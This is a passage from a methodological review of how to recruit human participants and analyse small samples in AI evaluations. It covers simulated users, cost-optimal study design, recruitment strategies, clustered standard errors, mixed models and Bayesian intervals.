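Checks on simulators can also fail. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built ten faults into simulated users, such as instructions to approve broken work or to favour one agent. Three existing sets of checks detected only five or six of the faults, and all three missed the favouritism. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had designed both the faults and the checks. Their measure of personal manner distinguished real users from faulty simulations fairly well (0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but it was much worse at distinguishing normal simulations from faulty ones (0.62). This suggests that even a normal simulated user differs noticeably from a real one.

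### Simulated people resemble one another

A simulator that is right on average can still be a poor substitute for a varied pool of participants. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, took three months of records from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. They gave language models a user's profile and history and asked them to predict the user's next action, such as liking a video or buying a product. They also compared how much each user's behaviour varied over time with how much users differed from one another.

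The ratio was about 0.29 for real people and between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated users. A ratio of 1 would mean that two different users are as alike as one user at two different times. Two hundred simulated users therefore vary little, and a confidence interval based on the differences between them would be too narrow for real users.

The models needed each person's own history to make useful predictions. On yes-or-no actions, Qwen3-235B had an F1 score of 0.26 with the user's own history and 0.12 without it. Another user's history was no better than none. This limits how well models can stand in for missing participants, whose histories are also unavailable.

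Survey answers show a similar loss of variety. In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked 45 models to predict what share of people chose each answer in 20 collections of surveys and experiments. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that predicts an equal share for every answer scores 0. The best model scored 40.8.

Part of the cause may be instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. It improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but made them worse where people were most divided. An assistant learns to give one good answer, while a simulator of a divided public has to give several. Predictions were also worse for specific groups than for the population as a whole, by 1.2 points for groups defined by gender and 9.9 for groups defined by religious practice. (The researchers chose questions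 on which groups differed strongly, so the loss would probably be smaller on others.)

Larger models did better on these surveys, and newer ones may well score higher. General ability seems to help less in conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found no reliable link between general ability and similarity score among models outside the GPT family. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was not much better at passing for a particular user than an untrained version of the small model Qwen3-8B.

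Telling the model whom to play or how to behave has mixed effects. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customers Indian names and a home in Mumbai, the calibration error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points. Kenyan names and a home in Nairobi raised the error for Kenyans by 8.6 points. Some of this may be chance, because there were only 18 tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told a simulator to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but its similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

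HumanStudy-Bench, the recreation of 12 classic experiments, shows the same trade-off. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a detailed backstory raised Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with human findings on individual judgement from 0.50 to 0.67, but lowered it on strategic games from 0.51 to 0.20. A team with no data from Kenya cannot tell whether its description made the simulated Kenyans more or less realistic.

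### Stress tests and trained simulators

Simulated users are good for finding faults. If an agent cancels the wrong order, the conversation shows that it can make that mistake, even if the customer was simulated. A developer can tell simulated customers to change their minds or give contradictory details, then repeat the same tests after every update. Someone still has to read the failed conversations, because a simulated customer can cause a failure by not following its instructions. An agent that passes every test may still fail with people who behave in ways nobody thought to simulate.

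Simulated users can also make the same request many times, whereas a person would get bored and learn from the earlier attempts. In the original τ-bench tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight of eight attempts was only about 25%. This result measures how consistent the agent is with one customer, so it does not depend on having a varied group of customers.

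Training on human conversations can make a simulator more accurate. *ChatBench* split its 396 questions into 237 for training and 159 for testing. The researchers trained GPT-4o on people's conversations about the first set and had it play the user on the second. They then compared its accuracy on each question with people's:

| Method | Correlation when GPT-4o is the assistant | Correlation when Llama-3.1-8b is the assistant |
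|---|---|---|
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Assistant answers alone, with no user | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Before training, the simulated user made too few of the mistakes people make and often got a question right on every attempt. Training corrected much of this, but with Llama-3.1-8b the trained simulator was only slightly better than leaving out the user.

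The training and test conversations were also split by question, not by participant. Each participant discussed several questions, so most people in the test set probably had conversations in the training set too. Showing that the simulator also works for new people would require a test set of participants who are absent from the training set.

Other trained simulators have had mixed results. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares simulators' ratings with those people gave after 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing. At every model size, trained simulators matched people's ratings better than simulators that were only prompted. But when Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four models that others had trained to imitate users or human behaviour, the agent did worse with them than with people. The researchers attributed this to the models' difficulty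 in following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

### Correcting simulated results with a few people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then giving people a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard. The human results can do more than confirm or contradict the simulation. A team can also use them to correct it:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \bar{S}_{\text{all}} + (\bar{H} - \bar{S})_{\text{checked}}$$

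Here $\bar{S}_{\text{all}}$ is the simulated success rate on all tasks. The bracket is the human success rate minus the simulated success rate, both on the tasks that people also tried.

Suppose an agent succeeds with simulated users on 75% of 1,000 tasks. The team picks 100 of the 1,000 tasks at random and gives each to a different person. On these 100 tasks, the agent succeeds 72 times with simulated users and 60 times with people. The correction is −12 percentage points, so the estimated success rate with people across all 1,000 tasks is 63%.

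How much the simulation improves the estimate depends on how often its results match people's results on the same tasks. The 100 human results alone would have a standard error of 4.9 points. If the simulated and human results differ on 14 of the 100 tasks, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 3.7 points, as precise as about 175 human attempts. If they differ on 28 tasks, the standard error is about 5.1 points, so adding the thousand simulated conversations makes the estimate slightly less precise. Giving the simulated results less weight would avoid that loss, but they would then add little.

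*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) estimates how many simulated answers a researcher can safely count. Its method uses questions that people have already answered to find how many simulated answers can be used before the confidence intervals become too narrow to contain the human result at the intended rate. The paper interprets this number as the model's effective human sample size. For example, if simulated answers to a yes-or-no question are off by 10 percentage points, a 95% interval from more than about 96 of them will usually miss the truth. Adding more answers narrows the interval around the wrong value, a problem known as the Big Data Paradox.

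Neither method makes up for having few participants, and a correction applies only to people like those whose data it was based on. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the simulated success rate was 50%. Correcting it with data from speakers of Standard American English would have raised it by 0.6 points, but the right correction for speakers of African American Vernacular English was to lower it by 10.6 points.

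## Choosing participants and tasks on a limited budget

A team that can afford only a few dozen participants has to choose them carefully, whether it reports their results alone or uses them to correct a simulation. It also has to decide how many tasks to write and how many of them each person should try. A sensible order is:

1. Write down the claim that the benchmark should support.
2. List the ways in which users and their tasks are likely to differ.
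3. Run a small pilot.
4. Estimate the variance components from the pilot.
5. Divide the budget between people, tasks and attempts.

Suitable participants depend on the claim a team wants to make. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* limits its human standard to adults with an upper secondary education because real-world situations require abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and with schooling. A team testing a homework tutor for 12-year-olds would need different participants. The paper also warns that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability, so a system that beats 99% of the sample may still perform worse than the most capable people.

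The list of differences has to draw on sources outside the sample, such as complaints or the experience of support staff, because a small pilot will miss many habits. Users of a booking chatbot might differ in eyesight, first language and experience with chatbots. Their tasks might range from making a simple booking to moving three appointments for a child.

In a hypothetical pilot, ten people each try the same ten tasks, and their success rates have a variance of 0.055 across people. Some of that is luck, because even ten equally able people would not get identical scores. If the residual variance is 0.15, luck contributes 0.15/10 = 0.015, which leaves 0.04 for real differences between people. Similarly, if success rates have a variance of 0.065 across tasks, subtracting 0.015 leaves a task variance of 0.05. To plan a comparison of two systems, the team would have everyone try both and apply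 the same method to the differences between the two systems' scores.

### Dividing $6,000

Suppose that it costs $40 to recruit and brief a person, $50 to write and check a task, and $5 to pay for one attempt. Each person can try a different selection of tasks, provided that every task gets about the same number of attempts. The team gets the most precise average when the last dollar spent on each item reduces the variance by the same amount. Applied to the variance formula, this gives a simple rule for the amounts to spend:

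$$\text{people} : \text{tasks} : \text{attempts} = \sigma_P\sqrt{c_P} : \sigma_T\sqrt{c_T} : \sigma_E\sqrt{c_E}$$

Here each $\sigma$ is the square root of a variance component and each $c$ is a unit cost. With the pilot's estimates, the ratio is 1.26 : 1.58 : 0.87, so about a third of the money should go on recruitment, 43% on tasks and the rest on attempts. That pays for roughly 50 people, 50 tasks and 300 attempts, or six attempts per person.

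| Design for about $6,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 8 people, each trying all 63 tasks | 0.078 |
| 84 people, each trying 5 of 10 tasks | 0.076 |
| 50 people, each trying 6 of 50 tasks | 0.048 |

The pilot's estimate of the participant variance is very uncertain. If individual averages follow a bell curve, a result of 0.04 from ten people on ten tasks is compatible with a true value of 0.01 or 0.09. These would call for different designs:

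| True participant variance | Best design for $6,000 | Its standard error | Standard error with 50 people, 6 of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 people, 12 of 60 tasks | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| 0.04 | 50 people, 6 of 50 tasks | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 0.09 | 68 people, 3 of 45 tasks | 0.054 | 0.056 |

(The residual variance changes too, because the three components must add up to 0.24 for pass-or-fail results with a 60% success rate.)

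The best number of people more than doubles between the first row and the last, but a team that keeps to 50 loses little precision in either case. The pilot's estimate of participant variance matters much more for the total budget. A standard error of 0.048 would cost about $4,300 if the true variance were 0.01 and $7,600 if it were 0.09. A team unsure of the variance should lean towards more people, because the 30-person design would have a standard error of 0.064 if the variance turned out to be 0.09, while the 68-person design would have one of only 0.046 if it turned out to be 0.01.

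At these prices the pilot itself costs $1,400, though the team can reuse its ten tasks.

The best way to spend a rating budget also depends on the aim, as Pandita and colleagues found when they varied the number of ratings per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) examines three collections of conversations that people had labelled for emotion. A second extra label on the same item improved predictions less than half as much as the first. When the aim was broad coverage, spreading labels over many items worked better than concentrating them on fewer items at all 15 simulated budgets, and the difference was significant at 14 of them. The paper cautions that this is not a rule for every project.

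If cheap but biased ratings are also available, for example from an AI judge, the team can split its budget between these and more expensive ratings. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive how to do this while keeping the estimate unbiased. Their method saves most when some examples are much harder than others.

Whatever the split, every record needs a code that identifies its participant, because nobody can estimate the participant variance without one.

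### Four ways to recruit

| Recruitment | Method | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw people by chance from a list of the target population | Averages for everyone on the list, with a confidence interval |
| Stratified | Divide the list into groups and draw by chance within each | The same averages, and separate estimates for groups with enough people |
| Quota | Accept volunteers until each group reaches its planned size | Averages for the population, if volunteers resemble the rest of their group |
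| Deliberately varied | Pick people for contrast | That a problem exists, or that a result appears in very different people |

A random draw gives a representative sample only if most of the people drawn take part. If a clinic invites 500 patients at random and 50 accept, its sample is closer to a group of volunteers than to a random sample of patients.

Stratifying often improves precision less than researchers expect. In the clinic where success falls from 90% among the youngest patients to 50% among the oldest, stratifying by age would reduce the variance of the average by only about 6% with one booking per patient, because most of the variation is between patients of the same age. Stratifying helps more by ensuring that the sample includes older patients.

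Quotas are the usual choice because few teams have a list of their users. Quotas correct only for the traits they cover. The clinic's online panel had the right range of ages but too many experienced chatbot users, so a quota for chatbot experience would have helped more than one for age.

Deliberately recruiting a varied group works well in early testing. If a clinic finds that a teenager, a blind patient and someone who reads little English all get stuck at the same step, it should fix that step. But their average success rate can't be used to estimate the rate for all patients, because the clinic chose how many of each kind to include.

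### When a small group needs more people

Oversampling means recruiting more of a group than its share of the population. It makes sense when the team wants to make a claim about that group, or when a failure affecting the group would do serious harm. It is wasteful if only the overall average matters and the group's members cost as much to recruit as everyone else and their results vary as much.

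Suppose that 5% of users rely on a screen reader. A random sample of 50 would include two or three of them on average, and about one sample in thirteen would include none. Given the pilot's variance components and six tasks per person, the team needs about 28 screen-reader users to estimate their success rate on these tasks to within 10 percentage points. It would have to recruit about 560 people at random to find that many. The team would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between screen-reader users and others.

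Oversampling makes the overall average less precise. If half of the 50 participants use screen readers, each of those 25 has to count for much less in the average than each of the others. The average is then about as precise as one from 28 people drawn at random.

### When to stop recruiting

Some teams recruit participants until the results stabilize. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) did this in *PICON* for a test of persona agents, which are language models that play a particular person. An AI interrogator asks the agent 50 questions about that person's life and looks for contradictions, false claims and changed answers. To set a human standard, they paid 63 people $30 each to go through the same interview.

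The researchers used snowball sampling, in which participants help recruit others. They recruited in five waves, bringing the total to 20, 30, 41, 53 and then 63 participants, and compared each enlarged pool with the previous one. Average internal consistency stayed between 0.89 and 0.90, and no comparison on any of the three measures was statistically significant, so they stopped recruiting.

This test was very unlikely to find a difference between pools, because each pool contains the one before it. In the last comparison, 53 of the 63 people were in both pools. The ten newcomers would have had to differ from the others by more than two standard deviations, on average, to produce a significant result. Comparing the ten directly with the earlier 53 would have detected a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

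Even a better test would show only that recruiting more people through the same channel was unlikely to change the average. Most participants were in their twenties to forties, all could chat in English, and the sample leaned towards Koreans. If existing participants keep inviting similar friends, the average will settle on the value for that social circle. Similarly, the success rate at the clinic that recruits through its chatbot could settle at 88% while the true rate is 70%. To find out whether the channel matters, a team has to recruit some people through a different one and compare the two groups.

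Kim and colleagues acknowledge that snowball sampling limits how representative their standard is. They avoided crowdsourcing platforms because they feared careless or AI-written answers. That choice is reasonable if the aim is to show that real people can stay consistent under questioning. The sample is less suitable for deciding exactly how consistent a persona agent should be, since the right level may depend on age or language.

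Fixing the number of people in advance, or stopping once the confidence interval is narrow enough, is safer than stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant. The confidence interval rule also needs a minimum number of people, because a small group can have similar results by chance. Stopping at the first significant difference is a mistake because each check is another chance of a false positive. If there is no real difference, a team that checks five times at evenly spaced points, using the 5% level each time, will still find one about 14% of the time.

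### PRISM and the limits of breadth

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most ambitious attempts to recruit broadly for AI evaluation. A total of 1,500 people born in 75 countries filled in a survey about themselves, and 1,396 of them then talked with some of 21 language models and rated the answers in 8,011 conversations. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and paid £9 an hour for a task of about 70 minutes. They matched samples from the United Kingdom and the United States, each of at least 300 people, to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. They also ran 33 separate national studies so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not dominate.

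The choice of participants affected which model came out best. In one experiment, Kirk and colleagues let random groups of 10 to 100 people pick a favourite model and checked how the whole national sample had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the rest of the sample liked less. Groups of only men generally made worse choices for the US sample as a whole than mixed groups of the same size. Even the most popular model in the US sample was the top choice only 45% of the time.

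Rankings also differed by region. One model rose seven places among participants from Africa, and another fell seven places among those from Asia. These shifts are weak evidence that preferences differ by region, because only 60 participants were born in Asia and the researchers found that even random samples of 100 people hardly separated the ten best models.

PRISM still missed most of the world's population. All participants spoke English and worked through one online platform, and 65% were white. Nine were born in India, but none lived there. Of those from the Middle East, 94% were from Israel, so results for "the Middle East" mostly reflect Israelis.

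These numbers support the common objection that broad recruitment can leave too few people in each group to draw conclusions about any group. Dividing 1,500 people by ten regions, two genders and six age bands would give 120 groups averaging about 12 people each. Kirk and colleagues concede that their study is underpowered for so many sparse combinations. Merging small groups produces larger ones but can hide who is in them, as the Middle Eastern figure does.

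A small sample can't support separate estimates for many groups, but that is a poor reason to recruit only one kind of person. A broad sample can give a better overall average, and it can show that people differ widely even when it is too small to show which groups differ. Before recruiting, a team has to choose between estimating results for particular groups and including a wide range of people. With 50 places, it could reserve 28 for one group that needs its own estimate and use the other 22 for variety, but it could not make separate claims about five groups.

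### Finding more varied tasks

Usage logs supply real requests, although they leave out people who don't use the system. A team can keep a few heavy users from dominating the sample by drawing users at random, then taking one or two conversations from each. Logs also pose the greatest privacy risk, because people who asked a chatbot about an illness did not write the question for a public benchmark. Removing names may not protect them if other details identify them, and rewriting those details can make the task easier or harder.

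Near-duplicate tasks make a collection look larger than it is. If 100 tasks consist of 20 basic requests in five versions each, and the difficulties of two versions of the same request correlate at 0.8, the 100 tasks provide about as much information about difficulty as 24 unrelated ones. Keeping one version of each request saves money, but the team should record how many it removed. If a third of users ask how to reset a password, a benchmark that counts this request once measures performance across kinds of request, and its average may be far from what users experience.

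Researchers can also let participants choose their own tasks. PRISM's participants chose what to talk about, but were asked to have two conversations on anything, two on their values and two on something controversial. This produced many subjects that a small research team might not have thought of, but it made the results harder to interpret. If men rate a model lower than women do, that may be because the two groups asked it about different things. The researchers partly got around this by using questions that several people happened to ask. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked some version of "Does God exist?", so the researchers could compare their opinions on nearly the same task.

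Participants' own tasks also raise privacy problems. PRISM includes conversations about abortion, disputes at work and intimate relationships, each linked to a detailed profile of the participant. These details help researchers study differences between people, but they also make individuals easier to recognise. The researchers used codes instead of names, obtained consent and prohibited attempts to identify people, but they warn that some risk remains.

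### Field tests

A field test observes people using a system in realistic conditions. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of NIST's ARIA programme that covered seven applications from five organisations. Testers tried to learn about a television series without spoilers, plan a meal or plan a trip. Under the published instructions (NIST, 2025), field testers had a "Free Play" session on any topic they liked before each set scenario, and they could send as many messages as they wanted in every session. The set scenarios let researchers compare people on similar tasks, while the free sessions can bring up requests that the designers did not foresee.

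Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, report risk scores for three of the applications, from 0 (best) to 10 (worst):

| Application | Fixed prompts | Field test |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 2.80 |

The fixed prompts made two applications look safer than the field test did, but made the third, a meal planner, look much riskier. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed the meal planner's faults, that it may handle automated single prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble normal use. Missed faults can't fully explain the difference, because trained annotators answered five of the same questions about both kinds of dialogue and also gave the field dialogues lower risk scores on four of them. The prompts were certainly narrow, since all eight concerned hamburgers and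 hot dogs for the Fourth of July.

Only 19 field testers contributed opinions to these scores, and the researchers declined to rank the models because their method does not yet measure uncertainty. The pilot provides stronger evidence that the type of test matters than it does about how risky each application is.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, tested chatbots inside people's own accounts, where the system may draw on earlier conversations. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Participants pasted 13 prompts into their chatbot and copied the answers back. When the researchers asked for company recommendations through the developers' interface, which has no memory of a user, the models named Tesla 93% of the time, compared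 with 35% in people's own accounts.

Personal history probably explains some of this difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because a consumer app can also differ from the developers' interface in its hidden instructions and settings. The participants were also pasting in someone else's questions, which the researchers acknowledge falls short of authentic use.

The method is expensive and hard to repeat. The researchers used only 13 prompts because people dropped out of longer pilots. They did not run a 514-question knowledge test in the field because of its cost; at a minute per question, it would take each person more than eight hours. An account's memory also changes with every conversation, including the test itself, so even the same participant cannot repeat the test under identical conditions. The answers may also reveal private details from earlier conversations.

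Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers add simulated user profiles to ordinary tests and check them against field data. The check is necessary because simulated profiles can exaggerate how much answers vary. On the recommendation questions, they generally produced even more varied answers than the real accounts did.

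## Analysing and reporting results from few participants

Careful recruitment does little good if the analysis treats every attempt as a separate person. Suppose six of a company's engineers try the same 20 spreadsheet tasks with an AI assistant. They complete 8, 11, 12, 13, 16 and 18 tasks, for 78 successes in 120 attempts, or 65%. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent gets a standard error of 4.4 percentage points and a 95% interval from 56% to 74%, which is much too narrow for a claim about other engineers.

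### Averaging within participants first

The simplest remedy is to reduce each person to one number:

1. Calculate each engineer's own success rate. The six rates are 40%, 55%, 60%, 65%, 80% and 90%.
2. Average them, which gives 65% again.
3. Divide their standard deviation, 17.9 points, by the square root of six. The standard error is 7.3 points.
4. Multiply by 2.57, the *t* multiplier for six people. The 95% interval runs from 46% to 84%.

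All six engineers tried the same tasks, so easy tasks would raise all their rates together without changing the spread between them. The interval therefore applies to similar engineers on these 20 tasks, but not on new ones. To compare two assistants, the analyst subtracts each engineer's rate with one from their rate with the other, then calculates an interval from the six differences in the same way.

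Averaging by person instead of by attempt can change the result if some people supply more data than others. Suppose five people make 10 attempts each and succeed 80% of the time, while a sixth makes 150 attempts and succeeds 40% of the time. The success rate is 50% across all attempts but 73% when averaged across people. Which figure to report depends on whether the claim is about the average attempt or the average person.

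### Clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error keeps all 120 results but allows those from the same person to be related. If $s_{ip}$ is the score on attempt $i$ by person $p$, $\bar{s}$ is the overall average and $n$ is the number of attempts, then

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_p \Big(\sum_i (s_{ip} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum is the number of tasks a person completed minus the average of 13. For the six engineers, these differences are −5, −2, −1, 0, 3 and 5. Their squares add up to 64, so the standard error is 8/120, or 6.7 points. This is about 9% less than the 7.3 points from averaging, because the formula measures the spread around the sample's own average, which is always closer to the sample than the true average is. Multiplying by $\sqrt{6/5}$ corrects this, and most statistical software applies such a correction.

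Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated clustered standard errors for benchmarks whose questions come in groups. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions. For human data, that would mean writing "120 attempts by 6 people".

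According to MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, no number of groups is always safe for this method. In favourable cases 20 can be enough, but in unfavourable ones 200 are too few. The worst cases include data in which one group dominates. In one simulation, half the data came from one of 201 groups, and tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time gave them almost 50% of the time. A benchmark in which one writer supplied half the questions would have the same problem.

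A useful check is to recompute the average without each participant in turn. It is 70% without the weakest engineer and 60% without the strongest. MacKinnon and colleagues show how to turn these leave-one-out results into a standard error, which tends to be more reliable than the usual clustered one. For a simple average like this, their method gives exactly 7.3 points.

If the claim also covers new tasks, the analyst needs two-way clustering, which adds the variance from clustering by person to the variance from clustering by task, then subtracts the part counted twice.

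### Resampling people and tasks

Resampling gives similar answers without a formula. A computer repeatedly draws six engineers from the original six, allowing repeats, and the spread of their averages estimates the standard error. If the claim also covers new tasks, each round also draws 20 tasks in the same way. The draws should match how the data were collected, as in the earlier work on raters who each judged many texts.

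With six people, resampling understates the standard error of their average by the same 9%, for the same reason. The resulting interval is also too narrow because it doesn't allow for how imprecisely six people's results estimate the true spread. If people's averages follow a bell curve, a 95% interval from resampling six of them contains the true average only about 87% of the time.

Resampling both people and tasks has the opposite fault of inflating the variance, because it counts the residual variance roughly three times. In the earlier example of eight people and 25 tasks, the two faults nearly cancel, and the estimated standard error is 0.091 compared with a true value of 0.088. Multiplying it by 1.96 would still give too narrow an interval.

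Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how badly resampling can fail on real results. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories. Tasks from the same repository are related, much like attempts by the same participant. Qiu repeatedly drew 40 tasks from a few repositories, resampled those repositories, and checked whether the resulting 95% interval contained the score on all 500 tasks.

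| Repositories in the sample | Intervals that contained the full score |
|---|---|
| 8 | 91% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 1 | 0% |

With one repository, every resample is identical and the interval has no width. A sample that small contains no information about how much repositories differ, so Qiu took that information from elsewhere. The method multiplies the ordinary standard error by

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

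where $m$ is the number of results from each source and $\rho$ is the correlation between two results from the same source. When Qiu estimated $\rho$ from ten other AI systems' published results, coverage rose to 94–95%, even with one repository. The method was less successful when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. On a mathematics benchmark with that score, coverage was only 76% in the most concentrated design.

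A team with six participants could borrow $\rho$ from a larger study in the same way. In the earlier example, differences between people made up a sixth of the total variance. If the same is true of engineers using spreadsheets, the ordinary standard error of 4.4 points becomes 8.9. The methods then compare as follows:

| Method for the six engineers | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
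| Treat all attempts as independent | 4.4 points | 56% to 74% |
| Cluster or resample by person, no corrections | 6.7 points | 52% to 78% |
| Average by person, with the *t* multiplier | 7.3 points | 46% to 84% |
| Borrow $\rho$ from a larger study | 8.9 points | 48% to 82% |

The last interval has a larger standard error than the one above it but is slightly narrower, because it treats the borrowed $\rho$ as known and uses a multiplier of 1.96. It relies on the assumption that the two groups of people vary to the same extent.

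### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates the participant and task terms together from the individual results. For pass-or-fail tasks, the usual version is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{pt}}{1-\pi_{pt}} = \mu + a_p + b_t$$

where $\pi_{pt}$ is the chance that participant $p$ completes task $t$. The left side, the log-odds, can take any value, so the model never predicts a success rate above 100%. Mixed models are especially useful when people have tried different tasks, because they can allow for one person having had a harder set.

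For example, *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compares people and language models on a grammar test with invented words, using a statistical model with a term for every item and every participant. People and language models did about equally well when averaged across languages, but the language models generally beat people in English and Spanish and did not in Greek or Catalan.

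In AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues fitted mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed models and simple averages gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the mixed models gave narrower confidence intervals, even when the averages drew on several runs of each question.

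The extra precision comes from extra assumptions. Models of this kind usually assume that question difficulties follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale. They often also assume that a question that is hard for one system is similarly hard for the others, which lets every system's answers help estimate each question's difficulty. If such assumptions are wrong, the intervals may be too narrow. NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check these assumptions.

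The models also show where the variation comes from. The systems averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about tables and one with logical arguments. On the table problems, they were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their scores varied more between questions. If a team found this pattern in people, it would gain little from repeating tasks and more from adding new ones.

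These results do not show that mixed models work with few participants, because the data contain many questions and no human users. With few people, the estimated participant variance can be zero. For example, if the true participant variance is 0.01 and the residual variance is 0.18, six people on 20 tasks would produce an estimate of zero about one time in five. The model would then calculate its interval as if everyone were equally able.

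Leaving out a random term causes a similar problem. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) finds that a mixed model can change which claims about the ranking of six language models hold up, but only if it includes the right random terms. The paper illustrates this with its own faulty first attempt. In a study where people try two systems, the system-by-participant interaction is easy to forget, and without it the interval around the difference between the systems is usually too narrow.

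### Bayesian methods for small samples

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against relying on the central limit theorem for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred results. The theorem implies that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve, which justifies the usual multiplier of 1.96 for 95% intervals. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and known true success rates. With 100 questions, the usual intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Ordinary resampling also performed poorly.

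The usual interval fails most obviously when everyone succeeds. If six people try one task each and all complete it, the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 61% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues also propose a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. Here it runs from 59% to 99.6%. Both alternatives had close to the intended coverage in the simulations.

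Both also assume independent results, so applying either to the engineers' 120 attempts would repeat the original mistake. For grouped data, the researchers use a model in which each group has its own success rate, drawn from

$$\theta_g \sim \text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the overall success rate and $d$ measures how alike the groups are. When $d$ is large, every group's success rate is close to $\theta$. In the simulations with grouped questions, only this method had the right coverage at every sample size. Clustered standard errors failed when there was little data.

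The simulations favour the Bayesian methods somewhat, because in the main tests the true success rates come from the same distribution (the prior) that the analysis assumes. When the researchers tried other true distributions, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the usual intervals.

With few participants, the prior for $d$ needs particular care. The paper's prior has an average of 1, which implies very large differences between groups. In the earlier example, people's success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points around 60%, which corresponds to a $d$ of 5. The paper's prior gives less than a 1% chance that people are that alike, so it would tend to make the interval for six people needlessly wide. A prior based on earlier studies of similar people would suit human data better.

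*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general set of Bayesian models, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. The models work with any amount of data but are particularly useful when there is little, such as fewer than 20 results per evaluation. They use partial pooling, which pulls extreme results towards the average when there is little evidence behind them. If the average success rate is 60% and one person completes two tasks out of two, partial pooling with the variances from the earlier example would estimate that person's true rate at about 71%. If they had completed 20 out of 20, the estimate would be about 92%.

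Partial pooling gives steadier estimates for individuals and small groups, but it cannot show how people outside the pool behave. The analyst also has to choose priors and check that the software fitted the model properly, which Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge takes much more work than a *t*-test. For six people who all tried the same tasks, averaging by person is usually good enough and easier for a reader to check.

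### Reweighting an unbalanced pool

Reweighting tries to correct for a pool with the wrong mix of people. Suppose nine experts and one novice try a system. The experts succeed 80% of the time and the novice 50%, so the average over the ten people is 77%. If half of the real users are novices, each group should count for half of the result:

$$0.5 \times 80\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 65\%$$

The new estimate is closer to the right mix but much less precise. With weights $w_i$, the effective number of people is

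$$\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

Each expert now has a weight of 1/18 and the novice has a weight of 1/2, so the effective number of participants falls from 10 to 3.6. Adding experts would hardly help, because no number of them could raise it above 4. Five experts and five novices would have kept it at 10.

Even 3.6 is optimistic, because the formula assumes that novices vary as much as experts do, and the team can't check that with only one novice. If the team had happened to recruit a novice who succeeded 20% of the time, the estimate would have been 50% instead of 65%.

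Reweighting can't fix an absent group, because there is nobody to give more weight to. Some analysts merge the missing group with a similar one, but this assumes that the two would have had the same results. Reweighting also can't correct for differences that nobody measured. Weighting the clinic's online panel by age, for example, would not have corrected for its members' extra practice with chatbots. The weights may also be wrong. If 30% of users are novices instead of 50%, the estimate is 71%. A team should publish the unweighted result next to the weighted one and say where the population shares came from.

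### What to publish

Readers can check these choices only if the team publishes enough detail:

| Subject | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | Where and how the team found people, how many it invited, what it paid and any ties to the researchers |
| Exclusions | How many people started, dropped out or were removed, with reasons, and the result with and without those removed |
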